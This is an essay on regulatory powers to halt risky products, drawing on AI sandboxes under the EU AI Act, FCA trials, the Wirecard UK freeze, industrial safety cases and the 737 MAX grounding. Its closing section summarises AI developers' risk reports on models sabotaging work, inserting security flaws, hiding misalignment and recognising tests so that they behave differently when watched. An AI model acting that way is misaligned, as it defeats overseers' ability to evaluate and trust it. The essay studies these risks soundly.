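Article 57 of the EU AI Act applies the same idea to AI by requiring every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The EU has since adopted the digital omnibus, which postponed the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027 (EUR-Lex). Few countries would have met the earlier date. Only Spain had a working sandbox in August 2025, according to research cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service. Spain's sandbox began with twelve high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on them for the guidelines it published in December 2025.

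In a sandbox, a provider develops, trains and tests its system for a limited time under a national authority's supervision, following a plan the two have agreed and possibly with real users. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the risk must be reduced. The EU AI Act lets the authority "temporarily or permanently suspend the testing process", or the provider's participation, "if no effective mitigation is possible" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). The authority must then inform the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act.

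The sentence does not make clear whether the mitigation condition covers both kinds of suspension or only the second. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), applies it to both. On that reading, before halting even a small test, an authority must consider whether the provider could fix the fault, which is stricter than Singapore's "at any time" standard. Article 57 also leaves the authority's ordinary powers unchanged.

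WilmerHale notes that providers stay liable for damage they cause during the test. Liability helps an injured person only if the provider can pay, and a start-up with an untested product may not be able to. The FCA addressed this in the home-sale trial by requiring the capital beforehand.

Stopping a trial should be even easier in an EU AI sandbox than in a financial one, because testing takes place before the system goes on the market. A suspension delays a launch and takes nothing away from existing customers. Systems already on sale are a partial exception. The Commission's draft rules of December 2025 admitted them if they were undergoing significant modification, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*. The hospital's booking model could have entered on that basis if its provider were rebuilding it. Halting the test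 would then stop only the new version, and the hospital could keep using the old one. The Commission published its final rules on 11 November 2026, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU law. The European Commission's *Article 58*, the legal basis for the rules, requires them to cover how participants leave a sandbox and how a trial ends.

The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for AI systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Some of those companies have hundreds of millions of users outside the sandbox, so one software update could put a successfully tested system into mass use.

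The FCA runs two schemes for testing AI. The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms that are still experimenting, and the FCA has announced that Anthropic is supporting its second group of participants. AI Live Testing is for firms with a mature prototype and plans for "imminent market deployment", according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026). Its first participants joined in October 2025 and included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA selects more firms for AI live testing*. They get help from FCA staff and from Advai, a London company that specialises in AI testing. Eight more firms began their tests in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year. An evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme* (2026).

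These participants differ from the start-up with the bill-paying app. NatWest already has millions of customers and a full licence, so it does not need a restricted licence to test an AI feature. If the FCA wanted the feature stopped, customers would lose it and keep their accounts. But the bank could also offer the feature to all its customers soon after the test, without asking the FCA to lift a cap on its licence.

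### How many trials regulators have stopped

Very few sandbox trials are publicly known to have ended early, and no regulator is known to have ordered one to stop. In the first year of the British sandbox, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50. Nine of those never began testing, some because they could not secure the partners they needed. Of the 41 that had tested or were still testing when the FCA reported in October 2017, one used its exit plan to close early because too few customers had signed up. The FCA said that every test had kept to its standard safeguards. It was more concerned that several banks had refused accounts to sandbox firms, which prevented some from running their tests as planned.

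Singapore's figures cover a longer period. Gan Kim Yong, who chairs the Monetary Authority, told parliament in October 2025 that the sandbox had accepted 19 firms (reprinted by Mondo Visione as *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question*, 2025). Fifteen had obtained full licences, and one of those fifteen had since ceased operations. The answer does not give the outcomes for the other four, which may still have been testing, left by choice, or lost their approval. Even if the Authority had revoked approval for all four, it would have stopped four trials in nine years.

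Such low numbers could mean that the system works. The FCA turned away about two thirds of applicants, and a careful regulator should rarely have to close a trial that it helped to design. They could equally mean that regulators dislike closing trials, or that six months with a few hundred customers is too short for serious faults to appear. The figures are consistent with all of these explanations. The argument that a sandbox trial is easy to stop therefore rests on how regulators design trials, because they have rarely stopped one.

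### Criticisms of sandboxes

One criticism is that regulators grow attached to the firms they host. A case officer helps a firm plan its test, follows the test for months, and is then among the people best placed to say that it should end. The FCA's indicators of success for its first year also support this criticism. They included that around 90 per cent of the firms that completed a test in the first group were moving towards a wider launch, and that at least 40 per cent had received investment. Each trial the FCA closed would have made such figures harder to report. The Monetary Authority presents its sandbox as a way to make Singapore a "smart financial centre".

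In the FCA's defence, the same list of successes includes the firm that closed early under its exit plan, so the FCA does not treat every ending as a failure. A firm must also apply separately for its restricted licence, so staff other than the case officer review the firm before it reaches customers. Closeness is also useful because a regulator that has followed a product for months knows how it works, whereas the official in the hospital example had to rely on the provider's staff.

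A related worry is that a place in a sandbox looks like a seal of approval. Guernsey's financial regulator says in GFSC's *Sandbox FAQs* that taking part is not an endorsement, and the FCA tells applicants not to apply in order to get one. Yet the FCA reported in 2017 that its oversight gave investors some reassurance, and counted this as a benefit. A regulator that later closes the firm down will therefore have to explain its decision to investors as well as customers.

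The evidence that sandboxes help is also weaker than their popularity suggests. In 2015 the FCA based its estimates of the benefits on research from other industries, such as a study of medical technology in which regulatory uncertainty lengthened the time to market by about a third. In 2017 it thought it was "too early to draw robust conclusions" about the effect on competition. Its figures on investment and launches have no comparison group. The FCA accepted 50 firms, partly for their promise, and rejected 96. The accepted firms would probably have attracted more money than the rejected ones even if the sandbox had done nothing. Tracking the rejected firms would have given at least a rough comparison.

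Later work is more favourable. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that sandboxes have reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology, but also cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the gains. Deloitte's *A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox* (2018), a survey of participants, found that most start-ups underestimated the time and resources they would need to prepare. Even so, the FCA (2026) reported that applications to its sandbox and a companion advice service rose 49 per cent over the previous year. Rising demand is good evidence that firms find the sandbox useful, but weak evidence that customers are safer.

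Another risk in the EU is that providers will pick the country with the least demanding sandbox. Marcelin expects national authorities to differ in money and staff, which would make this possible. The Commission's common rules are meant to narrow these differences, but they cannot give a small country more experts.

### From 500 customers to 5 million

A sandbox is meant to help products grow. Singapore admits a firm only if it intends and is able to offer its product more widely afterwards, normally in Singapore. Suppose the bill-paying app passes its trial in Britain, the FCA lifts the restrictions, and three years later the app has 5 million customers.

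| Safeguard | Trial with 500 customers | Licensed firm with 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on customers | Part of the licence | Gone |
| End date | After about six months | None |
| Relaxed rules | For the length of the test | Gone; the ordinary rules apply in full |
| Supervision | A case officer who follows the test closely | Whatever the firm's size and type call for |
| Exit plan | A condition of entry | Only what the ordinary rules require |
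| Refund guarantees and other tailored safeguards | Agreed with the FCA for the test | Only what the ordinary rules require |
| Ombudsman and compensation scheme | Available if the service is within their remit | The same |
| Legal power to stop the firm | Yes | Yes |

The firm now has to obey more rules than it did during the trial, and the FCA has lost none of its legal power. But the cap and the end date, which limited the harm a stop could do, no longer apply. The app now has 5 million customers and handles up to £1,000 a month for each, or £5 billion in total. Ten employees making fifty calls a day each would need forty years to speak to every customer, so the firm would send a message instead. If one customer in a hundred overlooked it, 50,000 households would miss their rent. A refund guarantee that a start-up could honour for 500 people is also a much larger commitment when it covers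 5 million.

Growth also reveals faults that the trial was too small to show. Suppose a defect in the model sends one customer in 10,000 into serious arrears. In a trial with 500 customers, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that it affects anyone. Among 5 million customers, it affects about 500. The FCA asks for groups large enough to give statistically relevant data, which works for common problems and for questions such as whether people like the product. But a trial large enough to find rare and severe faults would be too large to stop easily.

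A regulator could lift the restrictions in stages. In Guernsey, a firm at the end of its trial can operate without special conditions, continue under modified conditions, or leave in an orderly way. The FCA could likewise approve the bill-paying app for 50,000 customers, then for 500,000, and before each increase ask to see an exit plan that works at the new size. At 50,000 customers, the chance of catching the one-in-10,000 defect would exceed 99 per cent, and the defect would harm about five people.

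Lifting restrictions in stages slows down a good product, while rivals that never entered the sandbox can grow as fast as they like. The FCA would also have to decide in advance how large a firm can grow before it no longer needs permission to expand. If the FCA refuses an increase, existing customers keep the service they have. But once it lifts the last restriction, it can only act against a fully licensed firm, and by then many customers may have no other way to pay their bills.

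## Freezing a licensed payment firm: Wirecard's UK customers in 2020

In June 2020 the FCA stopped a payment firm much larger than a sandbox trial. Wirecard Card Solutions was the British arm of Wirecard, a Munich payments company in Germany's main share index. The firm issued electronic money, which people load onto a prepaid card or an app and then spend. It had an ordinary licence, with no cap on customers and no end date.

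According to Fowler's *How safe is the pound in your phone?*, the German parent company announced in mid-June that €1.9 billion, roughly a quarter of its balance sheet, was missing, and on 22 June that the money had probably never existed. The parent entered insolvency proceedings on 25 June. The next day, a Friday, the FCA barred the British firm from all regulated activity, and prepaid cards and payment apps that relied on it stopped working.

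### Changing a licence without the firm's consent

*The Electronic Money Regulations 2011* (2011) allow the FCA to change the terms of an e-money firm's licence without the firm's consent, including by requiring it to take or refrain from a specified action. The FCA needs one of five grounds, the broadest being that the change is "desirable in order to protect the interests of consumers". The firm need not have broken any rule. If the FCA reasonably considers it necessary, the change takes effect immediately, and the firm can contest it only afterwards, before the FCA or the Upper Tribunal.

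Cancelling the licence takes longer. The FCA can cancel on the same consumer ground, but it must first send a warning notice, consider the firm's reply and then issue a decision notice, which the firm can take to the tribunal. A ban on all regulated activity stops customers' cards as soon as it begins, just as a cancellation would. But the FCA can lift a ban with written consent, whereas a firm that has lost its licence must apply for a new one, and the FCA may take up to three months to decide a complete application.

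The FCA can also suspend a licence for up to twelve months, but only if the firm has breached a requirement, according to Better Regulation's *Regulation 52 Suspending authorisation etc*. The FCA did not name the regulation it used against Wirecard. It described its orders as "own initiative" requirements and did not accuse the British firm of a breach, which suggests it relied on the consumer ground.

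The AI Kill Switch Act would also make a company comply with an order before contesting it, but the government could issue one only after a serious incident, whereas the FCA could act if it feared one.

### Three sets of limits in eleven days

The freeze was the second of three sets of limits the FCA placed on the firm. The FCA announced the first two in *Requirements Have Been Imposed On Wirecard's Authorisation* (2020) and the third in *Wirecard can resume regulated activity* (2020).

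| Start | Could customers use their cards? | Main limits on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Yes | No paying out or reducing customers' money, except on customers' instructions |
| 26 June | No | No regulated activity; no disposal of any assets or funds |
| 30 June | Yes | Limits on where it holds customers' money and on transfers of its own assets |

The limits imposed on 19 June barred the firm from sending customers' money to its parent. A week later, the FCA also blocked payments that customers had requested.

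The government told the House of Lords that the firm had to show it could safeguard the money before the freeze could be lifted (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the HM Treasury*). According to *Avoiding a payments lockdown* (2020), by the Emerging Payments Association, the industry's trade body, the FCA wanted the money moved from a large bank in Germany to one in Britain. The FCA gave its consent on Monday 29 June, and the freeze ended at one minute past midnight, between three and four days after it began.

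Some services took longer to return. During the freeze, payment processors did not know which half-finished batches they could complete. Some payments neither reached their destination nor went back to the customer, and the association says this slowed the restart. Pockit, a prepaid card company, expected its accounts to work normally by 3am, and Anna Money, which offers business accounts, expected to be fully running by early afternoon, according to Lunn (2020), in *Wirecard UK unlocks customers' cash*.

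### Who lost access

The freeze began on a payday. Many of the people it hurt had their wages or benefits paid into Pockit accounts, which are easier to open than bank accounts. The BBC's *Wirecard* quotes a single mother in London who could not access £500 in benefits, was running out of gas and thought she might need a food bank. A part-time shop worker in Yorkshire could see her wages in the account but not withdraw them.

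The FCA referred benefit claimants to the Department for Work and Pensions, whose phone lines were closed at the weekend (Aikman, *Wirecard goes bust*). The department set up a temporary team to help Pockit customers, and the FCA suggested that people in distress might get a hardship payment from their local authority (City AM, *Wirecard's UK subsidiary scrambles to avoid collapse*).

Estimates of the number of people affected vary widely. The department referred to a "small number of claimants", while Aikman wrote of millions of people locked out. Financial IT's *EPA publishes review paper on FCA's shutdown of Wirecard Card Solutions* (2020) counts more than 1.8 million accounts at Pockit and Curve together. About 1.3 million of these were with Curve, whose app combines cards that people already hold with other companies. Those customers could still spend with the original cards, as a correction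 to Aikman's article acknowledges.

Pockit's roughly 500,000 customers are a better guide. Some will have had no money in their accounts that weekend, but users of Anna Money, the currency card FairFX and other brands add an unknown number. The best estimate is therefore the "hundreds of thousands" in *Martin Lewis* (Lekarski, 2020), an article on the consumer site MoneySavingExpert. It is unclear how many of them had no other money. The department's much lower figure covered only the benefit claimants it believed were affected.

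### The company behind the card

Most of these people had signed up with Pockit or another brand and had little reason to know that they depended on Wirecard. The Emerging Payments Association describes three ways an e-money firm can work. It can sell cards under its own name. It can issue the money while another company, called a programme manager, puts its brand on the card and runs the app. Or it can give another licensed company access to a card network such as Visa, without dealing with that company's customers.

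Pockit appears to have used the programme manager arrangement, since it told customers that Wirecard held their funds. In that arrangement the customer normally has a contract with the e-money firm as well as with the brand. So many of the people locked out probably had a contract with Wirecard, under terms they had accepted in an app with another company's name. Customers have to consent when a brand moves to a new e-money firm, but the association says they barely notice the change. A Pockit customer could have followed the German scandal in the news without realising that it involved the firm behind her card.

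The FCA may not have had a full picture either. It keeps a public register of agents, companies that provide payment services for an e-money firm, but distributors need not register, and firms report only some of their outsourcing. The association proposed that each e-money firm keep an up-to-date list of every company that relies on it, so that the FCA could see whom an order would affect. In an open letter sent during the freeze, the association, now called The Payments Association, estimated that more than 150 companies were affected.

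Few of those companies could have replaced Wirecard quickly. According to the letter, moving to another supplier takes several months. Curve changed how it processed transactions and got most of its services back a day before the ban ended. But it had no customer balances to move, because its customers' money was in their other accounts. Pockit would have had to move half a million customers and their money.

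A hospital that buys booking software built on another company's AI model is in much the same position as Pockit, and its patients know as little about that company as Pockit's cardholders knew about Wirecard.

### Whether the FCA had to stop everything

The FCA defended the freeze, telling the BBC that it could not lift the restrictions until it was satisfied that all clients' money was safe. After lifting them, it acknowledged that some customers had faced difficulties but maintained that its steps were "the right ones to protect everyone's money". Customers could not claim from the compensation scheme that protects bank deposits, because it does not cover e-money.

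The FCA had to consider that someone in the Wirecard group might move customers' money, or that the German insolvency might tie it up. Part of it might already be missing, in which case customers who withdrew quickly would get everything and leave the loss to the others. The FCA could not safely rely on paperwork, because EY, the parent's auditor, had just said that third parties had deliberately deceived it with false documents.

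In its letter the trade body backed the decision to freeze accounts while the FCA checked the money, and asked for a quick release. The paper it published in July was more critical and listed steps the FCA could have taken instead:

- It could have stopped Wirecard from taking new customers and let existing ones carry on.
- It could have let people spend what was on their cards but not add more.
- It could have exempted the companies for which Wirecard only provided access to a card network.

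The association's members had lost business, and Wirecard's British arm was a member, although it did not help write the paper. The case for exempting the network-only companies is still strong, because Wirecard held no safeguarded funds for them, so freezing their customers' cards protected nobody's balance. The FCA may not have known which companies these were. According to the association, Wirecard said, when asked, that it could not resume service for them.

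The other two options depend on the money being there, which the FCA was still checking on 26 June. The association argues that the risk of a shortfall was small because the money was with a large, sound bank, but an account at a sound bank can still hold too little.

The limits that the FCA kept in place after 30 June would probably not have been enough on 26 June. A rule about where a firm may hold customers' money protects customers only once the right amount is there. The FCA lifted the freeze when it was satisfied that it was, so the later limits worked partly because the freeze had come first.

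A stronger criticism is that the FCA could have acted the week before. On 19 June it already knew that €1.9 billion was missing in Germany, and it had the power to make the British firm take a specified action. It could have ordered the firm to move the money to Britain while the cards kept working. If the move had taken four days, it would have finished on 23 June, two days before the parent entered insolvency proceedings. The FCA said it had been working closely with the firm over the previous few days, but did not explain in either statement why the money could not move sooner. The German bank may have been slow, or the firm may have resisted.

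The FCA could also have capped withdrawals. If each of Pockit's 500,000 customers could have taken out £50 over the weekend, at most £25 million would have left the accounts. Customers would have gained little by rushing to withdraw, and the shop worker could have bought food. The regulations would probably have permitted the cap, but somebody would have had to set it on every card within hours.

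Better communication would have been an easier improvement. According to the association, the FCA had said it could not guarantee that cardholders' funds were safe, and programme managers were not allowed to reassure their customers. The association presumes that the FCA knew by Saturday that the money existed, and argues that a cautious update would have spared people much of their fear. If that is right, the FCA's silence is hard to justify.

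A longer freeze could also have caused the collapse that the FCA was trying to protect customers from. City AM reported that Wirecard's British arm would have to enter administration, a form of insolvency, if it could not get the ban lifted.

### Scrutiny and new guidance

Parliament examined the episode only briefly. In November 2020 FCA chair Charles Randell told MPs that Wirecard had shown how much payment firms matter to people's everyday lives, and that many customers think these firms are regulated like banks when the rules are much lighter (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). An informal group of MPs and peers reported on Wirecard in April 2021 and wanted regulators to have the technical understanding to keep up with complex firms, according to IBS Intelligence. Neither was an official review of the decision to freeze the accounts.

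The FCA issued new guidance on 9 July 2020, nine days after the freeze ended. PYMNTS's *UK Tightens Rules On Payments Firms In Wake Of Wirecard Debacle* linked the guidance to Wirecard, but the FCA had begun consulting on it in May, before the scandal broke. According to Fowler, firms must hold customers' money in separate, clearly named accounts and be able to identify each customer's share at any time. They must check their records against the money at least once every business day where discrepancies could arise, and they must plan for their own closure. Wirecard's British arm later went through a solvent wind-down, according to Osborne Clarke's *Stronger regulation lessons learned from Wirecard* (2022).

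Good records should shorten a future freeze, because the FCA will have less to check if a firm can immediately prove what it holds for each customer. But the guidance gives customers no right to any of their money during a freeze, and it did not extend the compensation scheme to e-money. Fowler thinks the scheme should cover it.

### When a firm fails without an order

Fowler distinguishes between customers of a payment firm losing their money and being temporarily unable to reach it. Wirecard's British customers lost only access, as a direct result of the FCA's order.

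Customers can also lose access to their money when no regulator has ordered a company to stop, as happened with Synapse in 2024. The American company connected finance apps to banks and kept the records of which customer owned what. It filed for bankruptcy in April, and the next month a breakdown between Synapse and its partner banks over those records locked more than 100,000 people out of their accounts. The court-appointed trustee estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers should have had. Like Pockit's customers, many of those locked out had chosen an app and had never heard of the company behind it, but they faced a loss of money as well as months without access.

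Britain has had similar failures. The Complaints Commissioner (2025), who reviews complaints about financial regulators, described a customer who paid money into an account with a payments firm in late 2023. Within a couple of days, the firm entered special administration, an insolvency procedure, and the customer lost access to the account. The FCA (2025) apologised for not acting sooner and admitted it had missed opportunities to investigate. In another case, reviewed by the Complaints Commissioner (2022), the FCA imposed requirements on a firm. The firm's board then put it into administration, and it emerged that the firm had not safeguarded customers' money.

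These cases support the FCA's caution over Wirecard. Customers lose a few days' access if a freeze proves unnecessary, but they can lose their savings if it comes too late. This comparison holds only if the freeze is short, and some last for months. ePayments, another e-money firm, suspended activity on customers' accounts in February 2020 after the FCA found weaknesses in its controls against money laundering. Customers were still locked out in December, and the FCA would not say when they would regain access, according to the Complaints Commissioner (2021). In another case, a customer told the Complaints Commissioner (2024) that about 30,000 people had been without their money for eleven months, since August 2023.

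Wirecard's freeze was short partly because the firm could satisfy the FCA by showing that the money was safe. ePayments had to repair its controls, which took far longer. A company ordered to halt a faulty AI model would often be closer to ePayments' position, because its customers would have to wait while it found and fixed the fault and convinced the regulator that the fix worked.

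## Safety cases and orders to shut down

A company that has never tried to prove its AI model safe would struggle to convince a regulator that a repaired version is safe. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and large chemical works have to write a safety case before they start operating. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting.

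### A safety case for one tank

Imagine a factory that makes resin in a heated tank. The reaction gives off heat, and cold water running around the tank carries that heat away. Above 120°C the reaction would heat the tank faster than the water could cool it, and the tank could burst and release toxic gas. A short safety case for the tank has four parts:

- Claim: the chance of a burst is below one in 100,000 a year.
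- Argument: a burst needs three failures together. The cooling has to fail, the automatic shutdown has to miss the rise in temperature, and the relief valve has to stick.
- Evidence: maintenance records show that the cooling fails about once in ten years. In tests, the automatic shutdown fails once in 1,000 attempts and the relief valve once in 100.
- Limits of operation: at most two tonnes of material in the tank, a monthly test of the shutdown, and no production while either safety device is out of use.

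Multiplying the three figures (1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100) gives a chance of one in a million a year, a tenth of what the claim allows. If an engineer who is tired of false alarms then disconnects the automatic shutdown, the chance rises to 1/10 × 1/100, or one in 1,000 a year. That is 100 times what the claim allows, even though no gas has escaped and the tank looks the same as before.

The multiplication also assumes that the devices fail independently. If both run on the same compressed air, and the air supply is down 1 per cent of the time, neither will work if the cooling fails during that time. That alone puts the chance back at one in 1,000 a year. A reviewer who checked only the test records for each device would miss the shared air supply.

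### When the argument stops being true

The operator of a British nuclear site has a legal duty to keep its safety case true. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses these sites, and its *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out the standard conditions. The safety case must identify the limits that safety requires, called operating rules, and the operator must comply with them at all times. The operator may not run a plant unless the safety devices are connected and in good working order. It must review its safety cases periodically, and ONR can order an extra review.

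Under these conditions, the resin factory would have to stop the tank as soon as the engineer disconnected the shutdown. ONR would not need to prove that gas was about to escape. When there is a safety case, an official only has to show that something the company wrote down as necessary for safety is no longer true. Without one, as with the hospital's leaking model, the official has to find the danger herself, and the company can dispute it.

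A safety case also helps an authority stop only the faulty part, so the factory can keep its other tanks running. The US drilling moratorium of 2010, which a court blocked, instead treated every deepwater rig as no safer than the one that had failed.

But a safety case can be wrong from the start. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and had missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

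### Powers to order a shutdown

An operator may fail to stop even when it has a duty to, so regulators have powers of their own. The table includes some American powers, which Perez surveys.

| Power | When the authority can use it | How the activity restarts |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear site licence, condition 31 | Whenever ONR directs; the condition lists no grounds | Only with ONR's consent |
| Prohibition notice, UK Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | An inspector believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury | The operator puts right what the notice specifies |
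| EU Seveso III directive, Article 19 | It must act if measures against major accidents are seriously deficient; it may act if the operator has not sent required reports on time | National law decides |
| US workplace safety law | The Secretary of Labor persuades a federal court that there is an imminent danger | The court's order decides |
| US Clean Air Act, emergency order | There is an imminent and substantial danger, and going to court first is impracticable | The order lasts up to 60 days |
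| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) emergency order | There is an emergency affecting air safety | Operators complete the fix the FAA requires |

Condition 31 covers any plant, operation or process on a nuclear site, and ONR decides how quickly the operator must shut it down. Other conditions let ONR halt a modification or an experiment while the rest of the plant keeps running. ONR can also require its consent before a plant restarts after a maintenance shutdown. The plant is already off at that point, so ONR can keep it off by withholding consent, much as a government could refuse to approve an AI model that has no customers yet. Even in the nuclear industry, a regulator with clear powers may not use them, as happened with the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 2001.

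An inspector can issue a prohibition notice even if the company has broken no law. The notice can take effect immediately, and it stays in force during an appeal to an employment tribunal unless the tribunal suspends it. The inspector may turn out to be wrong. In 2013 inspectors on a North Sea platform decided that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck unsafe, and served a notice on Chevron, which ran the platform. Chevron had the metal tested, and the results showed that nobody had been at risk of serious injury. The tribunal cancelled the notice, and in 2018 the UK Supreme Court agreed that the tribunal could rely on tests done after the inspection.

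Offshore platforms in British waters also need safety cases. Britain introduced the requirement after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* define major accidents to include fires and explosions that kill or seriously injure people, helicopter collisions and the failure of divers' life support. An operator cannot run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, and must then follow the procedures that the case describes. New regulations replaced the 2005 ones for most offshore waters in 2015 but kept the same basic duties.

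Article 19 of the Seveso directive requires member states to close a site in serious cases, and allows them to close all or part of one over a late report. An AI law could likewise require a shutdown when a provider's safeguards had plainly failed, and permit one when the provider had not kept its evidence up to date.

### Stopping in the right order

The resin factory cannot safely obey an order to stop by cutting the power. Its operators would have to work through a sequence:

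1. Close the valve that feeds raw material into the tank.
2. Keep the stirrer and the cooling water running while the remaining material reacts.
3. Wait until the tank is cool.
4. Drain it.
5. Switch off the stirrer and the cooling.

Cutting a plant's power first would stop the cooling while the reaction was still producing heat. American rules therefore leave emergency shutdowns to qualified operators, and California lets any refinery employee recommend one. Perez also describes automatic systems that bring a plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Attackers can target these systems too. In 2017 investigators found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

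A plant is in a safe state when it can stay as it is without harming anyone, relying only on people and supplies that are certain to be available. A nuclear reactor needs cooling after it shuts down to reach that state. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 6 to 7 per cent of full power and after a day about half a per cent. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts at first and 15 after a day. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and three of them melted down.

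A parked train can also be in an unsafe state. In July 2013 an engineer left a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He had applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. According to Perez, firefighters put out a fire in that locomotive and switched it off, following the railway's instructions. The air leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. In response, Canadian and American regulators issued new rules for securing parked trains.

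A hosted AI model stores no heat or pressure, and the provider can stop it instantly without damaging the servers. The danger comes from the tasks it leaves unfinished. Perez writes that a clean stop has to deal with each scheduled task and each instruction the system has already sent. For the hospital, a safe state would mean that every patient has one valid appointment, the booking program makes no more changes, and staff have a calendar they can edit. The hospital cannot reach that state yet because its calendar accepts entries only from the booking program. Once somebody changes that, the hospital could get there in minutes by refusing new requests, completing or reversing half-made changes, and then cutting off the model.

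### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA kept the Boeing 737 MAX out of service for twenty months after two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European regulator did so a day later. The FAA followed on 13 March, before anyone had formally established the cause. Its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air reach their safe state, on the ground, at their "soonest planned landing".

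Boeing's safety analysis for the MAX contained false assumptions. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a fault in MCAS within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten. Boeing had also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, but the analysis it gave the FAA still described the weaker version. The safety claim might have been true of the system the FAA thought it was certifying.

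The FAA lifted the ban on 18 November 2020, but each aircraft still had to meet conditions before it could fly:

- new flight-control software, which compared two sensors, limited how often MCAS could act and let pilots overpower it;
- new display software and a revised flight manual;
- changes to the wiring that controls the tail;
- a test of the sensors and a flight without passengers.

Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The FAA's orders let the aircraft return once their operators had proved that the risk was gone. Perez notes that the orders never set a date for the fleet's return and did not make it wait for the accident investigations to finish. He finds no equivalent sequence in AI law.

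About 390 of the aircraft were in service worldwide when the ban began. Airlines cancelled flights, kept older aircraft flying for longer and leased others, sometimes with crews. American Airlines cancelled about 115 flights a day in the summer of 2019. Southwest, the largest operator, could not fly 34 of its roughly 750 aircraft, and losing less than 5 per cent of its fleet reduced its operating income for 2019 by $828 million. Boeing set aside more than $8 billion for concessions to its customers. From March 2020 the pandemic reduced air travel so much that many airlines no longer needed the missing planes.

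The grounding of the 737 MAX was expensive but bearable, partly because it came early. Boeing still had more than 4,000 of the aircraft to deliver, and a grounding ten years later could have removed a large part of the world's short-haul fleet. Airlines could also put passengers on older 737s that their pilots already knew how to fly. The hospital has no older booking system to fall back on. If it could replace the model in six weeks, a twenty-month ban would do it no more damage than a two-month ban. But the first Monday without the model would be far worse for the hospital than 14 March 2019, the first full day of the US grounding, was for Southwest.

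### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers have started to publish documents that resemble safety cases. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also applied the conclusion to future models within a specified scope. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, agreed with the overall assessment.

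Anthropic published a similar report in early 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6. It describes a threat in which a model that powerful organisations rely on heavily, for example to write critical code, uses its access to manipulate decisions or insert security flaws. The company again rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR (2026) agreed, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak and based its agreement partly on the model's first weeks of public use, which had passed without a major incident. That record is relevant evidence, but the Nimrod's safety case relied on similar reasoning, backed by thirty years of flights, and was wrong.

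Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a much more detailed structure. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight main claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. Known misalignment will probably do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that affects the model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
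4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts will probably do little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

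The tank's safety case multiplied failure rates that engineers had measured. Anthropic has no comparable rates for these claims and uses words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" instead. It supports the third claim with evidence from earlier models, deliberately bad training, the actual training process and tests of the finished models. Having four kinds of evidence strengthens the case, but a single problem could weaken several of them, just as a fault in one air supply could disable both of the tank's safety devices. An obvious candidate, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

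A made-up example shows how much it matters whether a model recognises the tests. Say there is a one in ten chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and that tests would expose such a model nine times in ten. If the model passes, the chance falls to about one in 90. If the model usually recognises the tests, so that they would expose it only one time in ten, the same result lowers the chance only to about one in eleven.

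OpenAI also treats its tests as incomplete evidence, acknowledging in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot test a model in every possible situation. Contrary to its expectations, it found that models prone to thinking about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models.

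### What outside reviewers found

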